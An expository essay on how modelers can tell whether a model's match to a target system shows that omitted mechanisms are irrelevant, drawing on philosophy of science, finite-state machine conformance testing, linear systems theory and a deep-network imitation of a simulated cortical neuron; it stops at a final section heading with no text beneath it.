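# How to validate that a model of a system captured the behaviorally relevant level

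## What a matching model is said to show

Scientists often study a complicated system by building a simpler one that behaves like it. A model of a nerve cell may treat the cell as a single electrical compartment and ignore its branching shape. A model of groundwater may average the flow over blocks of rock tens of meters across and ignore the pores the water runs through. Each model leaves out most of its target system, and its makers need a way to tell whether they left out the right things. Checking this is a large part of validation.

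The usual check is to give the model and the target the same inputs and compare the outputs. The model matches the target if the outputs agree within a stated tolerance on a stated set of tests. Modelers often conclude from a match that an omitted mechanism does not matter. An omitted mechanism is a part or process of the target that the model does not represent, such as the cell's branches or the rock's pores. This inference is attractive because it yields a conclusion about the inside of the target without anyone having to examine it directly. Whether it is sound depends on exactly what the modeler concludes and what the tests varied.

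### Three claims

Someone who reports a match may be making any of three claims, which differ in how much evidence they need.

The prediction claim is that the model gives the target's behavior correctly within some scope. A scope is the range of inputs, conditions, interventions and outputs over which a claim should hold, and an intervention sets part of a system to a chosen value. Even this claim goes beyond the match, because the tests sample the scope and the claim covers all of it. The philosopher Wendy Parker (2020), in *Model Evaluation*, illustrates the difference with a model of storm surge, the local rise in sea level near a hurricane. Such a model may serve its purpose in one instance by giving one correct forecast. It is a stronger claim that the model is adequate across a context of use, meaning that forecasters who use it in the usual way, in the usual circumstances, are very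 likely to be right each time.

The omission claim is that X can be left out within the scope because it makes no difference there beyond what the model's variables already carry. A model can predict well even if this claim is false. If X always rises and falls with a variable in the model, the model can get every output right while that pattern holds, even if X produces a third of the output. Supporting the omission claim requires varying X separately, or having other good reason to think that varying it would change nothing. The choice of how to vary X can also lead critics to call the test circular.

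The mechanism claim is that the parts the model keeps work the same way as the corresponding parts of the target. Guest and Martin (2023), in *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks*, imagine two clocks with identical faces, one driven by clockwork and the other by a chip. As a model of the clockwork clock, the digital clock predicts the time the other shows, so the prediction claim holds. It leaves out what metal the gears are made of, but steel gears would show the same time as brass ones, so the omission claim holds for the metal. The mechanism claim still fails, because nobody could learn how the gears turn by studying the chip.

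The simulation literature has long made distinctions of this kind. Troitzsch's *Validating Simulation Models* uses a list from the simulation theorist Bernard Zeigler. A model has replicative validity if it matches data the modeler already has, and predictive validity if it matches data before they are collected. It has structural validity if it also "truly reflects the way in which the real system operates". The first two kinds concern prediction and the third concerns mechanism. The list has no separate entry for the omission claim, which may be one reason people overlook it.

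A model can reproduce a change without including its cause, as a case from Troitzsch shows. In the 1950s, almost all of the roughly 150 grammar schools in the German state of Rhineland-Palatinate had teaching staffs that were either mostly male or mostly female. By the early 1970s the staffs had mixed. A simulation reproduced this change from three assumptions: men and women were equally likely overall to fill vacancies, men stayed in their jobs about twice as long, and a school's chance of getting a new woman teacher rose with the share of women already on its staff. The simulation contained no pupils. But according to Troitzsch, the staffs mixed because girls were entering grammar schools in growing numbers and most small towns could not afford separate schools for them. It would therefore be a mistake to infer from the match that pupils did not matter.

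### Levels and conditional irrelevance

Modelers often state the omission claim in terms of levels, saying that a model has captured the right one. In *Downward Causation and Levels*, the philosopher of science James Woodward distinguishes levels of composition (atoms make up molecules, molecules make up cells) from levels based on independence, where one set of variables lets an investigator ignore another. He adds a further notion based on what people can feasibly calculate. The omission claim requires the independence sense, in which a level is a coarser or finer choice of variables for describing the target.

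Size and composition do not determine which variables an investigator can ignore. Atomic nuclei and electrons are both parts of molecules, yet a chemist can ignore the forces inside the nucleus but not the electromagnetic forces on the electrons. The nuclear forces are not entirely irrelevant, because if they were different enough there would be no stable atoms. But once a few numbers are fixed, such as the mass and charge of the nucleus, any further detail about the nucleus makes no difference to chemistry.

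Woodward's name for this is conditional independence or conditional irrelevance. Let E be the behavior to explain, L a large set of detailed variables and U a much smaller set of coarse ones. L is conditionally irrelevant to E, given U, when the following hold:

- some interventions on L change E;
- some interventions on U change E;
- while interventions hold U at a fixed value, further interventions on L that are consistent with that value leave E as it was.

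If the target's behavior is E = f(U, L), the last condition requires that f(u, l) = f(u, l′) for every value u in the scope and every pair of detailed states l and l′ compatible with u. In *Causal Complexity and Conditional Irrelevance*, Woodward uses the definition to specify when one may legitimately replace many lower-level variables with a few upper-level ones.

The standard illustration is a gas. Its full state takes six numbers per molecule, more than 10²⁴ in all, but nearly any rearrangement of the molecules that keeps the temperature and volume fixed also leaves the pressure unchanged. All, or almost all, of the arrangements that share a temperature must have the same effect on the pressure; it is not enough that many arrangements share one.

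Irrelevance of this sort is relative to E. The Hodgkin-Huxley model describes how a neuron produces an action potential, the brief electrical spike by which it signals, and one of its main variables is the voltage across the cell membrane. Woodward reads the model as implying that once this voltage is fixed, further molecular detail is irrelevant to the shape of the spike. Explaining the behavior of the dendrites, the branches on which a neuron receives its inputs, requires more detail and may need a model with up to 1,000 separate compartments. The behaviorally relevant level is therefore one whose variables suffice to fix the target's behavior within a given scope, and changing the scope can change the level.

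Woodward treats complete irrelevance as a limiting case and allows looser versions. The omitted details might make no difference for most values, for the values likely to occur, or after a brief settling time, or they might account for only a little of the variation in E. These claims are all reasonable, but they differ, and a modeler who says that X "doesn't matter" usually hasn't specified which one they mean.

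The model omits L, so it can be written as g(U). A match shows that g(u) is close to f(u, l) for the pairs of u and l that occurred in the tests, where each u often came with just one l. It doesn't establish conditional irrelevance, which by definition also covers all the other values of l that could have come with that u.

### Affirming the consequent

A well-known warning against reading too much into a match comes from the earth sciences. In *Verification, validation, and confirmation of numerical models in the earth sciences*, Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994) examined computer simulations of the kind governments use to judge sites such as the proposed nuclear waste repository at Yucca Mountain, Nevada. The International Atomic Energy Agency had defined a validated model as one that gives "a good representation of the actual processes occurring in a real system", which is a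 claim about mechanism. The evidence modelers offered for this claim was mostly agreement between simulated and measured values.

Inferring the claim from the agreement is an example of affirming the consequent, a fallacy of the form "if p then q; q; therefore p." Oreskes and her co-authors illustrate it with someone who promises to stay home and revise a paper if it rains. A visitor who finds that person at home revising cannot conclude that it is raining, because the person may have decided to work in fine weather. Likewise, if X does not matter, a good model without X will match, but a match does not show that X does not matter, because the model may match for other reasons.

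Oreskes and colleagues name several such reasons. More than one model can produce the same output. Two errors in a model can cancel, often with no outward sign. Modelers also tune their models, commonly by splitting the data in two, adjusting the model to the first half and checking it against the second. The check typically fails, so the modelers adjust the model again, and the second half of the data becomes part of the tuning. Oreskes and colleagues call the result "forced empirical adequacy".

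Guest and Martin find the same reversal in neuroscience, where researchers compare artificial neural networks with brains. Researchers can defend the claim that if a network does what people do, its activity will correlate with human data. But they often argue in the other direction, from the correlation to the conclusion that the network does what people do. Guest and Martin also point out that researchers apply their own rule unevenly. When a network labels a panda a gibbon because someone has changed the picture in ways no human would notice, researchers usually modify the network rather than conclude that networks are unlike people.

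A match can still be evidence, even though the argument from it is deductively invalid. Oreskes and colleagues accept that agreement with observation makes a model more probable, and more so as the observations grow in number and diversity. For the omission claim, diversity matters much more than number, because a match supports the claim only to the extent that it would have been unlikely if X mattered. If a model without X would have passed whether or not X mattered, more tests of the same kind add no support.

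Parker objects on different grounds: modelers usually know from the outset that their model is false, because they idealized it on purpose. Parker therefore thinks it is misguided to ask whether a match confirms the model, and that modelers should test whether it is adequate for a stated purpose. Some purposes also require the model to succeed in a certain way, for instance by predicting correctly "for roughly the right reasons", having taken account of the main factors at work. Parker also thinks a model is unlikely to succeed reliably across a whole context of use by luck, and more plausibly has properties that systematically help it succeed. This seems right, but the helpful property may only be that the model contains something that X has so far varied with. That would explain the reliable success without supporting the omission claim.

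### How a relevant mechanism escapes notice

A model without X can pass every test even though X matters to the target. This can happen in at least three ways, each easiest to see in a system small enough to write down.

A factor that affects the target's behavior may be constant in all the tests, so a model can match the target without including it. Suppose the target is y = kx, where k is a background condition that happened to equal 1 throughout. The model y = x then fits perfectly without k. If k falls to 0.5, the target gives 1 at x = 2, but the model still gives 2. The claim that the model predicts the target was true within a scope where k stayed at 1, but the claim that k does not matter was false even there. Some groundwater models have failed for this reason. Oreskes and colleagues cite a review of five studies that compared such models' forecasts with what happened years later.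 None of the models had predicted the future accurately, in several cases because modelers had calibrated them on records too short to include the range of natural conditions.

A fitted parameter may absorb the effect of a variable that the model omits. Suppose the target is y = x + h, and h equals x/2 in every test. The model y = 1.5x omits h but fits perfectly, and more tests of the same kind will not reveal the omission. If an intervention sets h to 0 at x = 2, the target gives 2 but the model gives 3. The model fails because its coefficient of 1.5 includes the contribution of h, which produced a third of the output in the original tests.

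In *UQ and Inverting Imperfect Models*, Tony O'Hagan (2016) works through a more realistic case (UQ stands for uncertainty quantification). A machine turns effort x into work y. Without friction, y would be 0.65x; with friction, it is 0.65x/(1 + 0.05x). A modeler who leaves friction out fits a straight line through the origin and hopes to recover the 0.65. With unlimited data, the fitted slope is 0.605 if the tests run from x = 0.1 to 2, 0.565 if they run from 0.1 to 4, and 0.529 if they run from 2 to 6. Extra data only make the modeler more certain of the wrong number. In the range from 2 to 6, going from 11 observations to 91 shrinks the uncertainty from 0.023 to 0.007, but the estimate stays near 0.53. Predictions are wrong mainly outside the tested range. The line with slope 0.605 predicts 1.21 at x = 2, where the machine gives 1.18, but 3.63 at x = 6, where the machine gives 3.00.

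A slope that changes with the range of tests is a useful warning that the fit has absorbed some other effect. This warning does not always appear, though, because in the example with h the slope is 1.5 over any range.

O'Hagan also adds an unknown correction term to the model for whatever it leaves out. Predictions within the tested range become good and improve with more data. The estimate of 0.65 does not improve in the same way, because for any slope there is some correction that makes the sum fit reality exactly, and the data cannot be used to tell these combinations apart. The corrected model therefore supports claims about predictions within the tested range, but not about the machine's efficiency. O'Hagan improves the estimate only by adding knowledge about friction from outside the data, namely that losses are zero at zero effort and grow from there.

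Finally, X may have a backup. Let the target be y = max(a, b), where a and b are two parts that normally carry the same value, and let the model be y = a. The model matches whenever the target runs undisturbed. It can also match when the modeler intervenes on b, the omitted part. Suppose a = b = 3 and the modeler ablates b (removes it or replaces its activity with an uninformative value), setting it to 0. Then y stays at 3, as the model predicts. This doesn't show that b is idle, because ablating a also leaves y at 3, and someone with the rival model y = b could conclude on equally good evidence that a is idle. To detect b's role, the modeler needs an intervention that the model y = a gets wrong. Setting a to 0 while leaving b alone is one, because the target still gives 3 and the model gives 0. Living neural circuits also have this kind of backup, as well as degeneracy, in which different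 mechanisms produce the same behavior.

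## Machines with a known number of states

For one kind of system, a finite set of external tests can prove that a model will match its target on every input sequence, however long. The proof requires an upper limit on the target's number of internal states, which testing cannot reveal.

The systems are finite-state machines, which are always in one of a fixed number of states. When such a machine receives an input, it produces an output and moves to a next state, possibly the same one. The output and the next state depend only on the input and the current state. A turnstile, for example, has two states, locked and unlocked. A coin unlocks it. If it is unlocked, pushing the bar lets one person through and locks it again; if it is locked, pushing the bar does nothing. The result of a push therefore depends on what came before.

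In 1956 the mathematician Edward Moore published a set of thought experiments about such machines. The experimenter can send inputs to a sealed box and watch its outputs, but cannot open it. Lee and Yannakakis, in *Conformance Testing*, credit Moore with the basic framework for testing problems. The relevant problem here is to find out whether the box behaves the same way as a machine whose full description is given. Engineers call the description the specification and the box the implementation. Here, the description is the model and the box is the target.

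Without further assumptions, no finite set of tests can show that the box matches the model, because the box may copy the model for the length of the longest test and then do something else (Vaandrager and Melse, 2024, *New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines*). Testers therefore start by assuming that the box belongs to a limited class of machines, most commonly all machines with at most m states. A test suite is complete for a class if every machine in the class that differs from the model fails at least one test.

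### The W-method

In the 1970s M. P. Vasilevskii in the Soviet Union and Tsun Chow at Bell Laboratories independently showed how to build a complete suite for this class. Their construction is now called the W-method. Kocsis, Koenders and colleagues (2026), in *Complete Test Suites for Effectful Automata*, illustrate it with a machine that reads a string of a's and b's and accepts the string if its second-to-last letter is an a. The machine needs four states, because it has to remember whether each of the last two letters was an a. A tester who has this machine as a model, and a sealed box as a target, would proceed as follows:

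1. Choose m, the largest number of states the box might have. The model has n = 4, and suppose that m is also 4.
2. Find sequences that take the model to each of its states. Here they are the empty sequence, a, ab and aa. Extend each of them by every possible input, so that the resulting set covers every transition as well as every state.
3. Find a set W of sequences that tells any two states of the model apart. Here it is enough to look at the answer straight away and to look again after one more a.
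4. Build the suite by joining a sequence from step 2, then any m − n or fewer further inputs, then a sequence from W. Reset the box before each test.

With m = 4, no further inputs go in the middle, and the suite has 14 strings of at most four letters. If a box with no more than four states responds correctly to all 14, it will respond correctly to every string.

*Small Test Suites for Active Automata Learning* (Kruger, Junges and Rot, 2024) divides the proof into two steps. The first shows that the tests visit every state the box can enter. After the sequences that reach the model's n states, the box responds to W in n different ways, so the sequences reach at least n different states of the box and leave at most m − n others. While any of these remains unvisited, some input from a visited state must lead to a new one, so each can be reached by adding at most m − n inputs to one of the sequences.

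The second step checks every transition. From each state of the box, the suite applies every input and then uses W to check that the box has moved to a state that behaves like the correct state of the model. If all these checks succeed, the box and the model will always produce the same outputs for the same inputs, because the suite has tested every input from every state.

Chow (1978), in *Testing Software Design Modeled by Finite-State Machines*, tried the method by hand on three software designs. One was a process control system with five states and four inputs. Testing it took 48 sequences, averaging three inputs each, and revealed an error that a tester could have missed even after exercising every transition, or every pair of successive transitions. In all three trials, Chow assumed that the correct version had the same number of states as the design (m = n). Chow wrote that "human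 judgment must be used" to estimate m.

The proof also assumes, as Lee and Yannakakis note, that the box does not change during the experiment and has the same set of inputs as the model. The W-method also needs a reset that always works. A living neuron is unlikely to stay exactly the same throughout an experiment or to return to exactly the same state at every reset.

The condition about inputs is easier to overlook. If the box has a backup, like the target y = max(a, b), a model without the backup can match the box's outputs on every sequence of the listed inputs. Disabling a part is not one of those inputs, so passing a complete suite can justify leaving out the backup only if the model's scope excludes ablations.

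Most models outside computing also match their targets only within a tolerance, which weakens the method. *Complete FSM Testing Using Strong Separability* (2025) shows that the usual test suites can be incomplete when outputs need only be similar, not equal. This is because two outputs can each be similar to a third without being similar to each other. With a tolerance of 1, an output of 5 is similar to both 4 and 6, so a test that relies on the difference between 4 and 6 may fail to identify a state. Completeness is restored if the tester uses sequences that separate the states more strongly.

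### What each omitted part costs

The suite grows exponentially in m − n, because the tester has to try every sequence of inputs in the middle of each test. In the example with a's and b's, allowing for one extra state roughly doubles the number of tests. A single omitted part can add more than one state. Vaandrager and Melse point out that each additional two-valued variable in the box could double its number of states, and they see no sensible way to keep m small when the tester cannot look inside.

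For the four-state model, the numbers are as follows if the box may also contain parts that the model omits, each of which can be on or off:

| Omitted on/off parts | States the box may have | Strings in the suite |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 14 |
| 1 | 8 | 239 |
| 2 | 16 | 61,439 |
| 3 | 32 | about 4 billion |

To support the omission claim that X does not matter, an experimenter has to allow for the states that X might add, and just three on/off parts make a complete suite too large for most experiments. Setting m = n avoids the extra tests, but it assumes that the target has no more states than the model.

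Moore illustrated this growth with machines that work like combination locks. Suppose the target is a lock with 20 states that receives one bit at a time. A correct bit moves it forward one state, and a wrong bit sends it back to the start. It outputs 1 on the twentieth correct bit in a row and 0 at every other step. Suppose also that the model always outputs 0, so it needs only one state.

Only one of the 1,048,576 sequences of 20 bits produces a 1 when the lock begins from its starting state. The lock passes every shorter test. The tester also cannot find the code one bit at a time, because 19 correct bits produce the same output as none. With n = 1 and m = 20, the W-method requires all 1,048,576 sequences. If the tester sets m at 19, the suite stops at 19 bits and misses the fault. Yannakakis (2006) observes in lecture slides that a tester must still try every combination even after being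 told that the box is a lock and how many states it has.

Instead of assuming that the system has few states, Vaandrager and Melse assume that each of its states lies within k inputs of a state that the model's own access sequences reach. They prove that several standard test suites, including the W-method's, are also complete for this class of machines. For a 55-state model of the network software in the FreeBSD operating system, with k = 2, the class includes machines with up to 9,309 states. A lock with a long code falls outside the class because its fault is too many steps away. Vaandrager and Melse leave open how often real faults fall within it.

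Another response is to use fewer inputs in the middle of the tests. Kruger and colleagues describe a coffee machine that has a button for tea but never dispenses any. In one partly learned model of the machine, the tea and espresso buttons never change the state. Leaving those two buttons out of the middle of the tests cuts the suite from 112 tests to 12. The shorter suite is complete only if the buttons don't lead to any hidden states, and Kruger and colleagues say that a tester can't check this from outside. The test design therefore assumes the omission claim.

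### What a long run of passes shows

Testers who cannot run a complete suite often draw test inputs at random to get a statistical guarantee instead. Suppose the draws are independent and come from the same distribution, and the model gives a wrong output on a fraction p of that distribution. The chance that n tests all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. This equals 0.05 when p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n when n is large. If the failure rate were higher, n tests would produce at least one failure more than 95% of the time. So after 3,000 tests without a failure, testers can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 0.1%.

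Medical researchers call this the rule of three and use it when a trial has found no cases of a suspected side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples of more than 30, and warns that finding no cases does not show that a treatment never causes the effect. The guide also tells reviewers to ask how thorough the detection methods were. The same question applies to tests of models, because a test that records only whether a neuron fired will not count a spike of the wrong shape as a failure.

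The bound applies only to the distribution that the tester sampled. For the lock, 3,000 random sequences of 20 bits have about a 0.3% chance of including the code, so they will almost certainly all pass. The tester will correctly conclude that the model fails on less than 0.1% of random sequences, since the actual rate is about one in a million. But the lock's owner enters the code every day, and the model is wrong every time. Random testing is also inefficient for finding a single bad sequence. Finding the code with 95% probability takes about 3.1 million random tests, roughly three times as many as trying each sequence once.

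A run of passes is weak evidence for a claim if the passes would have been likely even if the claim were false. *Normal-Tissue Absence, Rather Than Cross-Patient Prevalence, Limits a Fixed Splice-Junction Panel* gives an example from cancer research, where investigators look for pieces of RNA that occur in tumors and never in healthy tissue. A small set of healthy samples will probably not contain a rare piece, even if healthy tissue sometimes does. In a comparison with matched healthy samples, applying the 3/n limit to one liver cancer screen left only 8 of 981 candidates with good support for their absence from healthy tissue.

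### When states can be merged

Anyone who can observe the target's internal states can also judge a simpler model by checking whether its coarse states follow rules of their own. They do if the description is closed, meaning that its present values and any inputs determine its next values or their probabilities, so knowing the omitted details would not improve the prediction.

Two states of a finite-state machine are equivalent if no input sequence makes them give different outputs. A modeler can merge equivalent states, and merging all of them gives the smallest machine with the same behavior. Lee and Yannakakis note that this machine is unique except for the names of its states.

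For systems that involve chance, the corresponding test compares probabilities. A Markov chain is a system that moves between states at random, with probabilities that depend only on its current state. Suppose a chain has states 1, 2 and 3, and a modeler wants to merge 2 and 3 into a single state B. The merge works if 2 and 3 each move to state 1 with probability 0.3. From B, the chain then moves to 1 with probability 0.3 and stays in B with probability 0.7, however it moves between 2 and 3. A chain is called lumpable with respect to a grouping if, for every two groups, all the states in the first have the same total probability of moving into the second. This is conditional irrelevance for a system that changes over time, because once we know that the chain is in B, also knowing whether it is in 2 or 3 doesn't change the probability that it moves to 1 next.

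Now suppose that state 3 moves to state 1 with probability 0.5, while state 2 still does so with probability 0.3. The chance of leaving B now depends on which of the two states the chain is in, so B is no longer closed. But if the chain never enters state 3 during the tests, the chance of leaving B will always be 0.3, and the merged model will fit the data. The error will appear only when something, such as an intervention, puts the chain into state 3.

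Even tests that visit both states can miss the problem if they are too short. Suppose the chain enters 2 and 3 equally often and never moves between them. On the first step after entering B, the average chance of leaving is 0.4, so a merged model that uses 0.4 is exactly right for that step. Over longer periods the model becomes inaccurate, because the runs still in B are increasingly those in state 2, which leave more slowly. After ten steps the true chance of still being in B is about 1.5%, but the merged model gives 0.6%. A modeler can check for this without observing states 2 and 3 separately. If the time already spent in B helps predict when the chain will leave, the merged description has omitted something relevant.

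### What inputs cannot reach and outputs cannot show

In the early 1960s the engineer Rudolf Kalman gave an exact account of which parts of a linear system matter to its behavior. In such a system the state x is a list of numbers, and each step combines the old state with the input u by multiplication and addition:

x(t + 1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t), y(t) = Cx(t)

Here y is the output, and A, B and C are fixed tables of numbers. If every variable starts at zero, a brief pulse of input produces the outputs CB, CAB, CA²B and so on. Two systems with the same list of pulse responses give the same outputs for every input. If both systems have at most n variables and the measurements are exact, agreement on the first 2n pulse responses guarantees agreement on all the rest, so a finite test is again sufficient.

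A part of the state contributes to these responses only if the inputs can affect it and it can affect the outputs. A system with three variables shows what happens otherwise:

- p(t + 1) = 0.5p(t) + u(t)
- q(t + 1) = 0.9q(t) + p(t)
- r(t + 1) = 0.8r(t)
- y(t) = p(t) + r(t)

The input affects q through p, but q has no effect on the output. The output includes r, but no input affects r, so r stays at zero if it starts there. A model with only p therefore matches the system on every input when the system starts at rest. Engineers call q unobservable and r unreachable. Removing all unobservable and unreachable parts leaves a minimal model, which has the fewest variables that can produce the behavior.

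Kalman showed that any two minimal models of the same behavior differ only by a change of coordinates. Such models make the same predictions but can describe different mechanisms. Suppose two water tanks exchange water and leak. At each step, each tank keeps 0.8 of its own water and receives 0.1 of the other's. An experimenter can pour water into the first tank and read its level. One minimal model uses the two tank levels, which affect each other. Another uses their sum and their difference, which don't interact, since the sum shrinks to 0.9 of its value at each step and the difference to 0.7. Both models give the right reading after any sequence of pours. No test with this one inlet and one gauge can show whether the system consists of two connected tanks or of two separate stores that drain at different rates.

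Which parts are irrelevant also depends on the experimenter's equipment, so it can change even when the system doesn't. If someone attaches a sensor to q in the three-variable system, the model with p alone has too few variables to reproduce all the outputs. If someone finds a way to add 1 to r, the output rises by 1 and the increase then fades to 0.8, 0.64 and so on, while the model predicts no change. Similarly, an electrode that stimulates a previously inaccessible cell adds an input, and a new recording channel adds an output. The model still matches the system for the old inputs and outputs, but anyone who adds a new one has to work out again which parts the model can omit.

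## A cortical neuron imitated by a deep network

Nobody knows an upper limit on how many states a living neuron can have, so researchers who model one cannot build a complete test suite. Instead, they compare the model with the cell, or with a more detailed model of the cell, on a sample of inputs.

A neuron's dendrites branch from its cell body, or soma, and other neurons contact them at thousands of junctions called synapses. A signal arriving at a synapse triggers the release of a chemical that opens receptors in the dendrite's membrane. Current flows through these receptors and changes the local voltage. If the voltage near the soma rises far enough, the neuron fires a spike, which travels on to other neurons. Excitatory synapses make a spike more likely, and inhibitory synapses make it less likely. The membrane also contains ion channels, pores that let charged particles through, many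 of which open or close as the voltage changes.

A compartmental model divides the cell into up to several hundred short segments, each with its own voltage and channels, and calculates the currents between them. A point-neuron model treats the whole cell as one compartment. The best-known example is the leaky integrate-and-fire model, which adds up its inputs while its voltage leaks back toward rest, and fires and resets whenever the voltage reaches a threshold. It omits the dendrites and almost all the channels.

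NMDA receptors make the dendrites hard to leave out of a model. Many excitatory synapses have both NMDA and AMPA receptors, both of which respond to glutamate. AMPA receptors open when glutamate binds and close within a few milliseconds. NMDA receptors also require the surrounding membrane to be partly excited already, because magnesium ions block their pores at the resting voltage. The current through an NMDA receptor therefore depends on activity at neighboring synapses, and it lasts for tens of milliseconds. Several inputs close together on a branch can have a much larger effect than the sum of their separate effects.

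### The simulated cell and its imitator

In *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020) trained deep neural networks to reproduce the output of a simulated rat layer 5 pyramidal cell, a large neuron of the cerebral cortex. The simulation was a compartmental model from *Models of Neocortical Layer 5b Pyramidal Cells*, in which Hay, Hill and colleagues (2011) chose ion channel densities that made the model reproduce selected features of recordings from real cells.

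Each segment of the dendrites had one excitatory and one inhibitory input, for a total of 1,278. In any millisecond, each input either delivered a spike or did not, which allows more than 10³⁸⁴ patterns. Beniaguev and colleagues therefore used random input spikes and varied their rate and how quickly that rate changed. The cell fired about once per second on average.

For each millisecond, the network received the recent input spikes and predicted the voltage at the soma and whether the cell would fire. Beniaguev and colleagues first tried the method on a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, and a network with a single hidden unit was enough. Fully connected networks, in which every unit receives input from all the units in the previous layer, did not fit the layer 5 cell well at any size the researchers tried, but a temporal convolutional network with seven layers of 128 channels each succeeded.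 Each layer of such a network applies the same calculation to a sliding window of the previous layer's output, so deeper layers combine information over longer periods. The later journal version, *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (2021), gives the number of layers as five to eight.

On simulations not used in training, the network's voltage predictions had a typical error of 0.71 millivolts and accounted for 94.6% of the variance. Its spike predictions had an AUC of 0.9911, which is the probability that the network gives a higher score to a randomly chosen millisecond with a spike than to one without.

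An AUC of 0.99 does not mean that the network predicted 99% of the spikes. Spikes are so rare that a model that never predicted one would be right in 99.9% of milliseconds. To turn the network's scores into predicted spikes, Beniaguev and colleagues chose a threshold with a false positive rate of 0.2%, or about two false alarms per second, for a cell that fires about once per second. Some of these false alarms may be real spikes that the network predicted a millisecond early or late, which this method counts as errors.

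Beniaguev and colleagues also tested whether this kind of imitation works for unfamiliar inputs. They trained a small network with four hidden units on a single dendritic branch with nine synapses that received random spikes. They then activated the nine synapses one at a time, 5 milliseconds apart, in many different orders. Such regular sequences would almost never occur in the random training data, but the network's predictions of the peak voltage correlated at 0.99 with the simulated values. An earlier formula based on the order of activation had reached 0.86. The journal version reports that the network for the whole layer 5 cell also generalized well to inputs far outside its training distribution.

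These results extend the prediction claim to unfamiliar inputs. In a plain-language summary, Beniaguev, Segev and London (2021) went further and wrote that the network had "captured fully the complexity of the neuron". The tests do not show this, because they changed only the input to the synapses and nothing inside the cell.

### Removing the NMDA receptors

In another experiment, Beniaguev and colleagues removed the NMDA receptors from the simulated cell, leaving only AMPA receptors at the excitatory synapses, and trained new networks on the modified cell. A network with one hidden layer of 128 units did as well as the seven-layer network had done on the original cell, with an AUC of 0.9913 and a typical voltage error of 0.58 millivolts.

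This is good evidence that the NMDA receptors make the cell's input-output function more complicated. The ablation was not perfectly clean, because removing the receptors also reduced the current entering the cell. Beniaguev and colleagues added input spikes to keep the firing rate at about one spike per second, so the two cells differed in their inputs as well as their receptors. Other mechanisms also contributed some complexity, since a single hidden unit, which was enough to imitate the integrate-and-fire neuron, still failed to imitate the cell without NMDA receptors.

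The experiment also shows that whether one part of a neuron matters can depend on another part. In the cell without NMDA receptors, the new network's weights for synapses on the apical tuft, the branches farthest from the soma, were close to zero, so a modeler could have left those synapses out with little loss of accuracy. In the original cell, the weights for the same synapses were substantial, so it would be wrong to claim that they can be omitted there.

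The number of layers is only a rough measure of the cell's complexity. Beniaguev and colleagues call the size of their network an upper bound, because their training might have missed a smaller one that would work. In *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron*, Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues (2023) found much smaller networks that met the same threshold for a good fit (an AUC of 0.991) on the same data. The original convolutional network had needed about 10 million adjustable parameters. A standard recurrent network, which carries a memory from one step to the next, needed 266,000. Spieler and colleagues' own recurrent design, with memory units that slowly decay, needed about 53,000, and a version that first added up the inputs within each branch needed about 8,000. All these networks modeled the same cell, so much of the original network's size reflected its architecture.

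Comparisons that keep the architecture fixed are more informative. *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* compares simulated cells from layers 2 and 3 of human and rat cortex in this way. Networks with 128 units per layer predicted the human cell's spikes less accurately than the rat cell's at every network depth. The human cells have larger dendritic trees, and the current through their NMDA receptors rises more steeply with voltage.

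### What the network shows to be irrelevant

The network contains no ion channels, but it predicts the spikes and voltage of a cell that has many, so a model doesn't have to represent the channels to make these predictions within the tested scope. The channels still matter because they helped produce every output in the training data, and training built their effects into the network's weights.

The network can leave out the channels because the simulation is deterministic. The cell's starting state and the inputs it has received since then determine the state of every channel, so a network that receives enough of the recent inputs already has the information the channels would add. This holds only while nothing except the inputs varies. If an experimenter forced a channel open or set the voltage in one branch directly, the input history would no longer determine the cell's state, and the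 network has no variable to represent the change.

The properties of the channels were also constant, as k was in the example of y = kx. *Simulations predict differing phase responses to excitation vs. inhibition* lists a muscarinic potassium current in the layer 5 simulation. In living cells, acetylcholine can reduce this current and so make a neuron easier to excite. Acetylcholine is a neuromodulator, a signaling chemical that changes how neurons respond to their other inputs. A researcher could imitate its effect in the simulation by lowering the current. The network has no equivalent setting, so the researcher would have to generate new data and retrain it, as Beniaguev and colleagues did after removing the NMDA receptors.

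Learning raises a similar problem. Beniaguev and colleagues propose that in a cortex made of such networks, learning would change only the synaptic weights and leave the hidden layers fixed. Real neurons may also learn by changing the properties of their dendrites, though Spieler and colleagues note that researchers still debate how much they do. Data from a cell that never learns cannot show how much real neurons learn this way.

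Finally, the network's target was itself a model. Grace Lindsay, a computational neuroscientist, made this point in Quanta Magazine's *How Computationally Complex Is a Single Neuron?*, and added that nobody can yet record the full input-output function of a real neuron. Anything that Hay and colleagues left out of their simulation was missing from both sides of the comparison, so the match can't show whether it matters. Treating the network as a model of a real cell relies on two matches, between the cell and the simulation and between the simulation and the network. Even if both hold within a tolerance, the network may not match the cell within that tolerance, as with the outputs of 4, 5 and 6 earlier.

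### Simplifying a model in steps

A trained network replaces all of a cell's mechanisms at once. Researchers can also start with a detailed model and simplify it in stages, which shows what each simplification loses.

One group did this for neurons in the medulla, part of the fruit fly's visual system. The researchers built a detailed simulation of a motion-detecting circuit from the three-dimensional shapes of its cells in electron microscope images. The images did not show the properties of the synapses, so the researchers approximated them from what the synapses were known or thought to do. The simulation reproduced the direction selectivity of the circuit's T4 cells, which respond more strongly to movement in one direction than in others. The researchers then simplified the cells step by step until each was a single node with no shape. The simplest circuit could still detect direction,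 which suggests that this function does not depend on computation within the dendrites.

This is more direct evidence that a model can omit a detail than the cortical network provides, because the researchers varied the omitted detail, the cells' geometry, and compared the results. But it covers only one function of one circuit, in a simulation whose synapses the researchers had designed around their expected function. The NMDA experiment gives good reason not to extend the conclusion to pyramidal cells. Whole-fly simulations that use point neurons need the same kind of evidence for each behavior they are used to explain.

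A simplification can also remove a part but keep its effect. *Learning Hybrid Biophysical Neuron Models with Neural ODEs* (2026) replaces the dendrites of a detailed hippocampal pyramidal cell model with a small neural network that learns the current flowing between the dendrites and the soma. The resulting single-compartment model closely matches the voltage at the soma and runs up to 10 times faster. This match doesn't show that the dendrites are irrelevant, because the learned current reproduces their effect on the soma.

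### Predicting the spikes of real neurons

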